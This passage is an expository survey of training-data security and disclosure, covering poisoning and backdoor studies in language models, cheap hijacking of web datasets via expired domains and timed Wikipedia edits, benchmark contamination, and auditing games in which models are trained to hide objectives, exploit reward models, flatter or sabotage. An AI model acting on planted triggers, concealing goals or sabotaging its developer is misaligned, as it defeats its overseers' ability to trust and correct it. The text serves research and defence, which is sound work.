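Neither approach prevents a model from guessing personal details it never saw. The *Hubble* models trained on none of the biographies could still sometimes give a fictional person's nationality from the name alone, because names and nationalities go together in ordinary text. Differential privacy permits such inference because the pattern comes from many people and would remain without any one of them. A larger corpus may even make these guesses more accurate.

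## Whether larger training sets resist deliberate attack

Most personal details get into a training set by accident, but an attacker chooses what to plant and how often. Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *10 Security and Privacy Problems in Large Foundation Models*, classify attacks by when they happen. Poisoning happens during training, while evasion attacks tamper with the inputs to a finished model. Backdoor attacks combine the two. The attacker plants a fault during training that stays hidden until a trigger, such as an odd phrase, appears in the input. As of 2021, researchers had barely studied these attacks on models pretrained on unlabelled data.

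### A fixed share or a fixed number

A larger training corpus protects against poisoning only if an attacker must plant more documents as the corpus grows. If the attacker must control 0.001 percent of the documents, poisoning a corpus of a billion takes 10,000 planted documents, and poisoning one of 100 billion takes a million. If 250 documents are enough at any size, a larger corpus gives no protection. It may even help the attacker, because a larger crawl takes in more pages where someone could plant text.

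Earlier pretraining experiments generally assumed that poisoned examples made up a fixed share of the training data. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) offers a theoretical reason to expect larger datasets to tolerate more poisoned examples. It proposes that if the most efficient learner needs n clean examples to get a case right, the best defence can tolerate at most about N/n poisoned examples in a training set of N. If n is 1,000, that is about 1,000 poisoned examples in a million, or a million in a billion. This is a ceiling on what any defence could achieve, and ordinary training may fall far below it.

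### Altering a dataset after publication

An attacker could control even a fixed share of a dataset for little money. Publishers release many large image collections, including LAION's, as lists of web addresses and captions, so anyone who downloads a collection gets whatever is at those addresses that day. Some of the domain names had expired, and anyone who bought them could have put different images under the old captions. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, estimated that $60 would have bought control of 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images. For $1,000, an attacker could have controlled between 0.02 and 0.79 percent of each of ten datasets. The researchers knew of no real attack of this kind.

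They also found a weakness in the periodic copies of Wikipedia that developers use for training. The copying followed a predictable schedule, so an attacker could make a malicious edit just before a page was copied. The edit would remain in the copy even if an editor reversed it minutes later.

Carlini and colleagues notified Wikipedia and the maintainers of all ten datasets. Six of the maintainers adopted the main remedy, publishing a digital fingerprint of each image so that a downloader can reject any file that has changed. The researchers also added support for these checks to the most popular download program. However, the checks reject images that a website has merely resized, and they can't detect an image that was already malicious when the maintainer first listed it.

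### The 2025 experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025) tested the assumption that an attacker must control a fixed share of the training data. The team, from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, pretrained language models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens per parameter, and the two smaller sizes also on half and double that amount, so the corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 planted documents at random through each corpus and ran each configuration three times, for 72 models in all.

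The planted fault was harmless and was meant to make the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase but behave normally otherwise. The team measured its effect by comparing the perplexity of the model's output, which is how unpredictable each token is, with and without the trigger. A rise of more than 50 meant the text was visibly garbled.

With 250 documents, models of every size developed the fault, and perplexity rose by more than 200. None developed it with 100 documents. The 250 documents made up 0.0035 percent of the smallest model's standard training tokens but only 0.00016 percent of the largest model's.

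The 600-million-parameter model gives the clearest evidence that attacks don't need a fixed share of the training data, because only the amount of data changed. On about 6 billion tokens, 100 poisoned documents were too few. On 24 billion tokens, 250 were enough, whereas a fixed share would have required more than 400. The team tested only three quantities of them, so the number required could still have risen by a factor of up to 2.5 between the smallest model and the largest.

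They also resumed training an existing 6.9-billion-parameter model and planted a different fault, which made the model switch from English to German. They varied the share of planted examples from 0.1 to 5 percent, and the attack's success again depended mainly on how many planted examples the model had trained on. The same was true in fine-tuning, even when they increased the clean data a hundredfold.

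Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the extra clean text, but this can't explain the results for models of the same size. Two other explanations are conjecture. One is that ordinary text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it teaches the model little about how else to respond to the trigger. The other comes from the team, who found that packing many planted examples into one training step made each one less effective, and so suggested that a model needs a certain number of separate steps on planted text.

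Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behaviour. It also notes that getting a page into the training data is harder for an attacker than producing enough documents, since anyone who could guarantee that one web page was included could make that page longer. The experiments did not test whether the fault would survive post-training.

### Harder faults and later training

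*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) objects that producing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data, and that the largest model tested was much smaller than the leading ones. The 250-document result therefore doesn't prove that an attacker could plant a complex behaviour in a leading model with so few documents.

*SilentCall* (Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues, 2026) tested a more complex fault, which made an agent (a model that acts by using software tools) take an extra, unauthorized action when the trigger was present. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, the researchers varied the numbers of planted and clean examples separately. The model never learned the fault from fewer than 750 planted examples, and 750 were not enough when they made up 49 percent of the data. The fault became common from about 1,000. This supports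 the view that an attack needs a fixed number of planted examples, though more than for gibberish. However, the amount of clean data varied only fourfold, which limits the test.

The share of clean examples affected whether the backdoor stayed hidden. When there were at least as many clean examples as planted ones, 31 of 36 successfully poisoned models misbehaved on no more than 2 percent of requests without the trigger. When planted examples outnumbered clean ones, only 7 of 27 stayed within that limit. More clean data may therefore make a backdoor harder to notice without preventing it.

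In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in pretraining that made an agent run an attacker's program on the user's computer when a trigger appeared. They then put the models through clean post-training. The models had 0.6 billion, 1.7 billion and 4 billion parameters, and each trained on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1 percent were planted. When the trigger was ordinary text that a user's request might naturally contain, the fault appeared at least once in 32 attempts for 13 percent of requests in the smallest model, 52 percent in the middle one and 93 percent in the largest. When the trigger was a rare string, the figures were 2, 4 and 10.5 percent. Hu and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at retaining a rare association through later training, but they did not test this explanation.

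The attack succeeded much less often when the planted share was smaller. In single runs of the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare trigger, cutting that share from 0.1 to 0.01 percent reduced success from 20 percent of requests to 0.8 percent. At 0.0005 percent, or 2,500 documents, success was 1.4 percent, and the researchers attribute the slight rise to chance. Those documents contained about 500,000 tokens, slightly more than the 420,000 that reliably produced gibberish in the 2025 experiment. The harder fault therefore seems to need far more text than gibberish does, though some of the difference may come from post-training.

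Every corpus in the experiment had 100 billion tokens, so the experiment can't establish whether an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus or a fixed number of poisoned tokens. The difference would be large for a leading developer with a 10-trillion-token corpus. The largest attack tested used 100 million poisoned tokens, or 0.1 percent of the corpus. That number would be only 0.001 percent of the developer's corpus, and keeping the share at 0.1 percent would take 10 billion poisoned tokens.

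### Planted opinions

An attacker may want to change a model's opinions rather than plant a hidden trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues, 2026) trained models on data that included planted text favoring one of two rival companies, such as Boeing over Airbus. The planted text made up the same share of the data for every model, while model size ranged from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters, with about 40 training tokens per parameter. The paper measured how much more often each model preferred the favored company than a clean model of the same size did.

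Multiplying the planted share by the size of the corpus gives the approximate number of planted tokens. The table pairs models that were trained on similar numbers of planted tokens but whose planted shares differed tenfold. The results are from before post-training.

| Planted tokens | Smaller model | Shift | Larger model | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 270,000 | 65 million parameters, 0.01% planted | 9.5 points | 709 million, 0.001% planted | 11.1 points |
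| About 560,000 | 150 million, 0.01% | 16.0 points | 1.3 billion, 0.001% | 11.2 points |
| About 2.7 million | 65 million, 0.1% | 18.6 points | 709 million, 0.01% | 17.6 points |
| About 5.6 million | 150 million, 0.1% | 20.1 points | 1.3 billion, 0.01% | 18.7 points |

Three of the four pairs are close, as expected if the number of tokens matters more than their share of the training data. But the larger models may have learned more from each token, which would hide some of the effect of dilution.

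Clean post-training had the opposite effect from the one Hu and colleagues observed. At a planted share of 0.1 percent, it reduced the shift from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 points in the largest. This may be because post-training includes many ordinary questions and answers that can correct a general preference, but hardly any examples that would correct a response to a secret trigger. Neither study tested this explanation.

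### Why dilution protects records better than triggers

*Hubble* found that models memorized the same inserted texts less well in a larger corpus. This seems to conflict with the constant-number result, but the studies changed different things.

| Study | Kept the same | Changed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Hubble* | Model size and number of copies | Corpus, from 100 billion to 500 billion tokens | Weaker memorization |
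| Souly and colleagues | Number of planted documents | Corpus, usually together with model size | Similar success |
| Pallakonda and colleagues | Model size | Planted and clean examples, separately | Number mattered more than share |
| Graf and colleagues | Planted share | Corpus and model size together | Steady or growing shift before post-training |
| Hu and colleagues | Corpus, planted share and number | Model size | More success in larger models |

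The two studies also measured different things. *Hubble* tested recall of particular texts, and those with the most copies stayed easy to detect even in the larger corpus. The 250 planted documents in the 2025 experiment differed in wording but all trained the model to give the same simple response, so they are more like one heavily repeated text than 250 separate ones.

A corpus also contains many other names, birthplaces and universities that compete with the details in a biography, while it may contain nothing that competes with a rare trigger. This could explain why dilution works better on records, but none of these studies compared records and triggers directly.

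Dilution might weaken triggers over longer training. The models in the 2025 experiment trained on only 10 to 40 tokens per parameter, far fewer than is usual for current models. When Souly and colleagues continued training on clean text alone, the language-switching fault slowly weakened, much as the *Hubble* models' memorization of texts faded when those texts appeared only early in training. If planted documents are far enough apart, the effect of one might partly fade before the next appears, and 250 documents might no longer be enough.

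### Damage that does depend on the share

Some attackers may want to make a model worse at everything, and a larger corpus does offer some protection against that. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted different shares of language models' training data and measured the rise in perplexity on clean text. The relative rise approximately followed

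Δ = Cεᵃ,

where ε is the corrupted share and C and a are fitted numbers. If a is 0.5, reducing the share to a hundredth reduces the damage to a tenth. A fixed number of corrupted documents therefore does less damage in a larger corpus, although larger models were also more sensitive.

The exponent was not a whole number, which is surprising because a small, smooth disturbance to a model at its best settings should normally cause damage proportional to ε². Halder and colleagues propose that rare but informative examples explain the difference. They proved that this can happen in a much simpler model, but that it also happens in language models is only a hypothesis.

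*The Eminence in Shadow* (2025) shows mathematically how both patterns can occur in one attack on an image classifier. The backdoor's chance of failure falls exponentially with the number of planted images, while the loss of accuracy on ordinary images grows with the planted images' share of the training set. If this applies more widely, planting the same number in a larger corpus would make a backdoor only slightly less effective and harder to notice in ordinary tests. The derivation assumes that the planted images contribute independently, which real training does not guarantee.

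Seddik and Seddik (2026) offer a different explanation in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*. In their simplified classifier, an attacker who plants a smaller share of the training data needs a stronger, more visible trigger. If the share falls by a factor of 100, the trigger must be 10 times as strong for a classifier with fixed features, but only about 3.2 times as strong for one that learns its own features. They say this is consistent with the constant-number finding. It explains that finding only partly, because the language-model experiments kept the trigger the same while the share fell.

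### Filtering and other defences

Planted text can affect a model only if it survives the developer's filters. Graf and colleagues estimated the chances of this for comments on public web pages. They found comment sections on 3.4 percent of a sample of crawled pages. In simulations, 71.9 percent of planted comments survived the extraction of text from the page, and 5.5 percent of those survived filtering. Multiplying the three rates gives about 0.13 percent, so an attacker who needed 250 surviving documents would have to target roughly 190,000 pages. That is an obstacle, but an automated campaign could overcome it. Planting text in automated advertisements would not work, because their text did not appear in what was extracted from the page.

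Rewriting web pages with another language model, as some developers now do, removed gibberish but preserved about two thirds of planted opinions. The fault in the 2025 experiment may therefore be easier to filter out than a persuasive falsehood. Graf and colleagues also suggest treating comments separately from the main text and comparing copies of a page saved at different times. They warn that languages with little text online may be especially exposed, since an attacker can more easily supply a large share of that text.

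*TraceGuard* (2026) searches image-text collections for the patterns that planted examples must share to influence a model together. It suppressed diverse attacks across 19 test configurations without information about how much of the data was poisoned. But it can remove harmless examples from a clean collection, and attackers who know how it works may be able to adapt.

Developers can also limit what a compromised model can do. Hu and colleagues recommend checking an agent's commands before they run, restricting its permissions and asking a person to approve risky actions. These measures don't depend on finding the planted documents or guessing the trigger. They are less useful against planted opinions, where the harm is in the text itself.

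### Small changes to inputs

An evasion attack needs no access to the training data. Researchers have known for more than a decade that imperceptible changes to an image can greatly alter a model's prediction. Halder and colleagues list several proposed explanations for this, which have different implications for web-scale training.

One explanation for models' vulnerability to deliberate attack is that they rely on patterns that help predict the right answer but are easy to disrupt. If so, training on more ordinary photographs might reinforce that reliance, since the same patterns would keep working on them. Another explanation, proposed in 2026, is that a model confidently assigns a concept to a far wider range of inputs than a person would. In that case, a web crawl full of recognizable cats would do little to teach a model which unrecognizable images are not cats.

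A larger crawl is also unlikely to cover the possible attacks by chance. A 224-by-224-pixel color image contains 150,528 numbers, and an attacker can raise or lower each one slightly. The model would have to learn to ignore such changes in general. Adversarial training tries to teach this by adding deliberately altered inputs with their correct labels, so it targets the weakness more directly than another billion ordinary images would. It may still offer little protection against kinds of changes that the training did not include.

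## What cannot be diagnosed when training is undisclosed

Developers usually need to know what caused a fault before they can fix it. Skewed web data, careless filtering and a planted document can all lead a model to the same wrong answer, and fixing one does not fix the others. Outsiders can see the answer and sometimes the model's parameters, but seldom how it was trained.

### One fault, several causes

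Suppose a chatbot often misunderstands people who write in African American English. The table lists five possible causes, each with its own remedy.

| Possible cause | Remedy | Record that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| The web contains too little of the dialect | Collect more, with speakers' consent | Amount of dialect text in the raw crawl |
| A filter removed the dialect | Change the filter | Amounts before and after each filter |
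| Unrepresentative text, such as song lyrics, repeats too often | Remove copies or reduce their weight | Number of times the model trained on each document |
| Raters preferred answers in standard English | Recruit raters who speak the dialect | The ratings and who gave them |
| Someone planted misleading text | Remove it and retrain | The sources of suspicious documents |

The mistakes themselves may not distinguish between these causes. By Bayes' rule, seeing a fault changes the odds of cause A against cause B like this:

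odds after = odds before × P(fault | A) / P(fault | B)

If a model would make the same mistakes in a dialect whether the web lacked text in that dialect or a filter removed it, collecting more mistakes does not change the odds between the two explanations. A record of what the filter removed could quickly settle the question.

There is also no reliable rule for identifying which stage of training causes these faults. Liu and colleagues based their 2023 survey on the premise that such faults come from the structure of the training data. Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found support for this view for stereotypes in *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*. They tested more than 780 saved versions of open models, many from successive points in the same training runs. In the smallest Olmo 2 model, the preference for stereotyped sentences rose most sharply in the first 7 percent of pretraining, and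 midtraining and post-training then changed it little. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) reports a similar pattern for cognitive biases, which depended more on the pretrained model than on the example answers used later.

Political preferences can come from post-training. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, compared seven pretrained models with their post-trained versions. They described disputes between two countries to each model, such as the shooting down of a military aircraft, and asked which country had acted more justifiably. Alibaba's pretrained Qwen 2.5 had no significant preference for or against China, but the post-trained version favored China by odds of about 18 to 1. In six of the seven pairs, post-training shifted the model in the direction they associated with its developer's country or region, although only Qwen ended up strongly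 favoring China.

These results are compatible because the studies tested different biases in different ways. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that the pretrained models may have had preferences that the study's questions did not reveal. But an investigator who assumed that every bias came from the web would have misidentified the source of Qwen's bias.

Even this simple comparison depends on developers disclosing how they trained their models. The pretrained version of GLM 4, from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved unlike the other six pretrained models, as if it had already been trained on instructions. Bladon and Bent could not check this from the public release, so they excluded the model from their conclusion about pretrained models.

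### Investigating a dialect

If the training data were available, someone investigating the chatbot could start by measuring how much of it is in African American English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) used an automatic classifier to look for the dialect in 12 public text collections. The classifier found it in 0.007 to 0.18 percent of documents in the general collections, and in an even smaller share of a collection restricted to educational text. The true shares may be smaller, because human annotators found features of the dialect in fewer than half of the texts they checked from those the classifier had labeled as African American English.

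The next step would be to compare the data before and after filtering. The Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus, which excludes pages containing words on a blocklist, has a public version without that filter. According to Deas and colleagues, the blocklist removed about 8 percent of all documents but 37 percent of those classified as African American English. They also tested 16 automatic filters for language, toxicity and quality on another collection, and 13 were more likely to remove African American English than standard English.

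Loosening the filters might not help much, because a lot of the dialect text is a poor guide to how people speak. Three native speakers annotated samples from the filtered corpus and judged that 51 percent of the texts with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Some were by companies imitating the dialect on social media. About 12 percent of the texts the classifier picked out shared long phrases with hip-hop lyrics. A developer who doubled the amount of this text could teach the model a caricature of the dialect. Deas and colleagues suggest that the choice of sources may matter more than the filters, since transcripts of ordinary conversation are rare online.

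The investigator would also have to examine post-training. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola and colleagues, 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 questions, each with a better and a worse answer, before and after using fixed rules to translate the questions and answers into African American English. The models chose the better answer 4 percentage points less often, on average, after translation. For the question "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one model preferred a refusal before translation but preferred the answer that supplied a PIN afterward.

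All 17 reward models gave higher average scores to answers in standard English than to versions translated into the dialect. But on pairs of texts written by people, only 6 of the 17 favored the standard version, so the preference may partly reflect unnatural translations. Mire and colleagues also found that the models favored replies in standard English even when the user wrote in the dialect. They could not trace these results to particular raters, because developers publish little about who the raters are.

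Finally, the investigator could retrain a small model with one ingredient changed. Yahia and colleagues compared 25 models that differed only in their pretraining data. Removing Reddit reduced gender bias on both of their tests, but it raised racial bias on one and lowered it on the other. Keeping only the documents that a quality classifier ranked in the top 10 percent raised one bias score by 3.7 points in one corpus and lowered the same score by 1.85 points in another. An outsider who knows that a developer used this classifier therefore can't predict its effect on bias without knowing the corpus.

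Retraining can also mislead. Across ten models that differed only in their random starting conditions, the overall bias score varied by about 4 points, but the score for bias about physical appearance varied by 19. An investigator who retrained once and saw a 10-point change on that measure could easily mistake random variation for an effect of the new data.

Without the data, the investigator could still measure the chatbot's errors in both dialects. If the developer had released the pretrained and post-trained versions, comparing them could suggest whether the problem arose in pretraining or post-training. The investigator could also fine-tune an open-weight model on good dialect text and see whether it improved. Fine-tuning might fix the fault without identifying its cause.

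But outsiders would still not know whether the developer's crawl had missed the dialect or its filters had removed it, how often the model had trained on lyrics, or whether its raters had scored text in the dialect lower. Deas and colleagues could not analyse the training data for GPT-4o or Llama 3. The public collections are a loose guide to what such models trained on, since the share of dialect text varied about 25-fold across the general collections.

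### Reconstructing CLIP's training set

OpenAI published CLIP's parameters in 2021 but has never released the images and captions used to train them. It did disclose an outline of how it collected them. As *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) summarizes, OpenAI searched public web sources for captions matching about 500,000 queries and capped the number of pairs it kept for each. *Multimodal datasets* (2021) called CLIP and several similar projects opaque and objected to the belief that scale makes up for noisy data.

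Researchers who wanted to know why CLIP was so robust therefore had to study substitutes. In one approach, LAION collected a public dataset the same size as CLIP's, 400 million pairs, and the OpenCLIP project trained public versions of the model on it. But LAION filtered its pairs with OpenAI's CLIP, as *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) points out, so a model trained on them may share the original's weaknesses. Finding the same weakness in both models would not show that it came from web data.

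MetaCLIP, released in 2023, avoids using CLIP as the filter. Its developers reconstructed the list of queries from OpenAI's description and used it to select and balance image-caption pairs from the web. But according to *DINOv2 Meets Text* (2024), balancing the captions doesn't necessarily balance the images, because many captions, such as "click to enlarge", don't describe the image.

These reconstructions let Mayilvahanan and colleagues count the drawings, paintings and similar images in a deduplicated version of LAION-400M. Such images made up at least 7.9 percent of the dataset, and nearly 14 percent by a less strict count, compared with 0.4 to 1.2 percent of ImageNet. The researchers could then remove these images and retrain, which showed that much of CLIP's performance on drawings came from drawings in its training data.

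That finding applies to models trained on LAION. It probably also applies to OpenAI's model, which learned from a huge web collection too. But OpenAI's data is private, so nobody outside the company can count the drawings in it. A different share of drawings might also explain why models trained on the two collections score differently on sketches but almost the same on ImageNet. Counting the drawings in both collections would be enough to test this explanation, but only OpenAI can do that.

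A reconstructed dataset may score as well as the original without containing similar images. *DINOv2 Meets Text* credits MetaCLIP's method with significantly improving CLIP's performance. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework for Fair Reward Split in Content Produced by GenAI* (2024) describes another public collection, DataComp-1B, that produced a model more accurate on ImageNet than OpenAI's. If several different collections can match or beat the same score, we can't tell from the score which of them most resembles the undisclosed one.

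### What a test score means

Secrecy also affects the tests used to compare models. Developers usually gather pretraining data from the same web on which researchers publish their tests, so a model may have trained on the questions and answers. Let c be the share of questions that were in the training data, m the model's accuracy on those, and t its accuracy on new ones. The observed score is

s = cm + (1 − c)t.

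Suppose a model scores 68 percent on a test and correctly answers every question that was in its training data. If none of the questions were in that data, its accuracy on new questions is 68 percent. If a fifth of them were, its accuracy on new questions is 60 percent, and if half were, 36 percent. An outsider who knows only the score can't tell these cases apart.

A larger training crawl can raise a model's test score without making the model better at new questions, because the crawl may contain more of the test questions. Suppose a model correctly answers every test question it saw in training and 60 percent of the others. If a larger crawl raises the share of seen questions from 5 to 20 percent, the score rises from 62 to 68 percent. This error can affect studies that compare commercial models trained on ever larger corpora, as well as tests of fairness or robustness whose questions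 are public.

Several studies reported that language models improved at mathematics after reinforcement learning with random or wrong rewards. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) notes that this happened mostly with Qwen2.5 on well-known tests, and seldom with models such as Llama. It concludes that Qwen2.5's pretraining data contained material from those tests, so the reported gains may be unreliable. It proposes replacing the tests with a program that generates new arithmetic problems.

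Removing exact copies of test questions from training data can leave reworded versions behind. *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) found many reworded test questions in the public training data of Olmo 3, despite the developers' strong efforts to filter out test questions. In controlled experiments, training on reworded questions raised scores on one reasoning test by up to 22 percentage points, while scores on a comparison test stayed flat. Gains on one programming test, however, carried over to another, so some of this training may teach a real skill.

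The paper could measure test contamination in Olmo 3 because anyone can search the model's training data. For closed models, outsiders often have to rely on the developer to report it. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported that a leading programming test was increasingly contaminated and recommended another one. Using questions written after a model's training ended avoids much of the problem even when the training data is undisclosed, but only if the developer gives an accurate end date.

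### Why membership inference is a poor substitute

Membership inference, in which an outsider tests a model to determine whether a particular document was in its training data, barely beats guessing for the average document. It also requires the outsider to have the document already, so it can't be used to find unknown material.

A weak test for whether a page was in the training data produces many false alarms when most of the pages tested were not. Suppose an investigator has a million pages in a dialect and the developer trained on 10,000 of them. A test that flags 10 percent of the pages used in training and 5 percent of the rest would correctly flag 1,000 pages and wrongly flag 49,500. Only about 2 percent of the flagged pages would have been in the training data.

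Combining the results for many pages can help. If the model predicts 10,000 posts from one blog slightly better than 10,000 similar posts that it can't have seen, the difference may be convincing even though no single result is. But it is hard to find posts that match in subject, style and date. Posts written after the model was trained can't be in its training data, but they also discuss newer events, which can make them harder to predict.

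Even a perfect test would leave most of the dialect case unexplained. It could show that a page was missing from the training data, but not whether the crawler missed it or a filter removed it. It also could not show who rated the model's answers.

### The illegal images in LAION-5B

Some problems in a training set may never show up in a model's behaviour. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that the LAION-5B dataset included links to images of child sexual abuse. They could compare the linked images with digital fingerprints of known illegal material because LAION had published the web addresses. LAION took the dataset offline and later released a cleaned version.

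Outsiders could not run the same check on the private collections behind commercial image models. Those collections may have been cleaner, and their developers may have run similar checks. But the lack of a scandal is not evidence that they were clean, because no independent researcher could have found a problem. *Shapley Values-Powered Framework* suggests that LAION has to filter more strictly than private developers do because it is open.

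The discovery also shows why examining a model's answers can't replace examining its training data. An image generator may refuse every illegal request even though its developer downloaded illegal images and trained the model on them. The people in those images have an interest in having them removed, whatever the model produces.

### An auditing game

In 2025, Marks and colleagues at Anthropic trained a language model to exploit flaws in the reward models used to score it, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of researchers then tried to discover this hidden objective. The three teams that had the model's parameters and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only use the model as a customer would, failed.

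This result doesn't show how much the training data contributed, because the fourth team also lacked the parameters. The successful teams might have succeeded without the data by using interpretability, the study of a model's internal workings. The teams may also have differed in skill, and one failure is a small sample. A better design would give some teams only the data, some only the parameters, some both and some neither, with several teams in each group. That would be hard to arrange, since nobody can play the game again after learning the answer.

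AI agents can repeat an audit from the same starting point as often as researchers like. In Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, an agent with tools for chat, interpretability and data analysis found a model's hidden objective in 13 percent of attempts. Pooling the findings of many agents working in parallel raised this to 42 percent. One clue was that the model recommended bottled water too often.

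Anthropic found that interpretability tools and semantic search of the training data were key to the agent winning the game. This is better evidence than the human game that access to the training data helps. But it covers only one planted fault, and Anthropic used the same game to develop and test the agent.

### Tracing answers to training text

With a fully open model, a user can do something similar for a single answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) finds passages of a model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. For one Olmo 2 model, it searches 3.2 billion documents, or 4.6 trillion tokens, covering pretraining, midtraining and post-training.

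Because reading the whole corpus for every answer would take far too long, the developers prepared an index that lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that follows it. Finding a phrase is then like finding a word in a dictionary. For each starting point in the answer, the tool looks up the longest passage that begins there and also occurs in the corpus.

Most of these matches are ordinary phrases, so OLMoTrace keeps only the least likely ones. It estimates how likely a passage is by multiplying the frequencies of its tokens, which favors long passages and rare words. For an answer of 458 tokens, the average in the developers' trial, it keeps 23 passages. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each passage and ranks them by how well their words match the conversation. The search and retrieval take about 4.5 seconds.

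In one example, a user could trace a statement about Seattle's Space Needle to web pages and judge whether the pages were reliable. In another, a calculation in the model's answer to a competition problem also appeared in its post-training data. GPT-4o rated the relevance of the first document shown for each answer on a scale from 0 to 3. The average was 1.82, so many of these documents were only loosely related to the answers.

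A match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer, as the developers emphasize, because the model might have written the same sentence without it. Some methods estimate the influence of each training example, but they need too much computation for trillions of tokens.

Small changes in wording can also hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code after renaming items such as variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source first much less often than a competing method. Each new name breaks a long match into short ones that many documents share. A stereotype would be even harder to trace, because it can come from millions of sentences with no wording in common.

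### How much investigators can find without the data

Many faults are visible in a model's behaviour, and someone deciding whether to use it may not need to know their cause. A hospital that finds a chatbot unreliable in Swahili can reject it without seeing its training data. Bladon and Bent found Qwen's preference for China without access to its training data, and could also tell which stage of training was responsible.

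Investigators can find some deliberately hidden faults this way too. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret preference for Russia's interests. They also trained the models not to confess. An AI investigator questioned each model without seeing its training data and made ten guesses about the behaviour. At least one guess was right in 35.5 percent of runs when the investigator could only chat with the model.

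The best tool raised this to 58 percent. It used another model to write many openings. The model under investigation then continued them as plain text instead of replying as a chatbot. Interpretability tools helped with some models but did less well overall.

A related tool recovered clues about the training data. Some of the models gave only praise to researchers from Anthropic. The investigator uncovered this favoritism by making one of them write the user's side of a conversation, where it generated users who said they worked at Anthropic.

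Success depended heavily on how the researchers trained the models. When a model learned its behaviour from documents describing it, the best tool worked in more than 80 percent of runs. When a model learned it from example conversations and was then penalised for confessing, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than about 2 percentage points. So an investigator who finds no fault in a model whose training is undisclosed can't tell whether it has none or has one that its training made hard to detect. Sheshadri and colleagues add that faults planted by fine-tuning may be easier to find than those that arise naturally.

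Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) had more success with an easier task, detecting sabotage in models that had not been trained to conceal it. A person working with an AI agent identified all three models that Anthropic had trained to sabotage the company, and did not flag either of two harmless ones.

Access to the data also has limits. Reading the 4.6 trillion tokens behind Olmo 2 at 250 words a minute, day and night, would take one person about 26,000 years. This is a strong objection to having people approve a corpus by reading it, but it matters less for diagnosis. Deas and colleagues searched for one dialect, and the Stanford researchers searched for known images, so both could use computers to process most of the data.

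Subliminal learning is a harder problem, because the training data can look harmless even to someone who reads all of it. In 2025, Cloud and colleagues told a language model that it loved a certain animal and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned another model on the numbers alone, and in some cases the second model began to name that animal as its favorite.

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* that subliminal learning is fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the original ones unchanged. In their experiments, the effect was strongest when the added set was neither very small nor very large, and it disappeared when they fine-tuned all the parameters.

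How often the trait appeared also depended on the wording around the question. A Qwen model mentioned wolves in 8.9 percent of its answers before fine-tuning and 50.4 percent afterwards, when the test began with the same standard instructions as the training examples. Without those instructions, the figure was only 12.9 percent. A behavioural test can therefore miss the trait, just as inspecting the data can.

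These results weaken subliminal learning as an objection to disclosure. The evidence comes from fine-tuning on a single model's output, so it doesn't establish that a web-scale corpus carries hidden traits in the same way. But it suggests that a useful record of training would include the text, which model wrote any synthetic data, and how the developer trained on that data.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's paid service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service changes the parameters, so Nief and colleagues used open-weight models instead. Whether their explanation also holds for the OpenAI models is still unknown.

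## How much developers disclose and whether disclosure would help

Developers hold many of the records that outside investigators lack. Some publish far more of them than others, and California and the European Union now require public summaries of training data. These summaries can help investigators narrow down the cause of a fault, but they are usually too general to identify it.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

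In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies on 100 indicators. Each indicator is a piece of information about how a company builds, releases or monitors its main model, and a company earns a point by disclosing it in enough detail. Seven companies wrote their own reports, and the researchers compiled the other six from public documents.

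The average score was 40.7. IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's three editions, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each. Training data was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. The table gives the percentage of points each company earned on two groups of data indicators.

| Company | How it got the data (12 indicators) | What the data contain (5 indicators) |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 100% | 100% |
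| AI21 Labs | 92% | 0% |
| Writer | 58% | 40% |
| Google | 33% | 0% |
| Meta | 33% | 20% |
| Anthropic | 25% | 0% |
| Alibaba | 17% | 20% |
| DeepSeek | 17% | 20% |
| Amazon | 17% | 0% |
| OpenAI | 8% | 0% |
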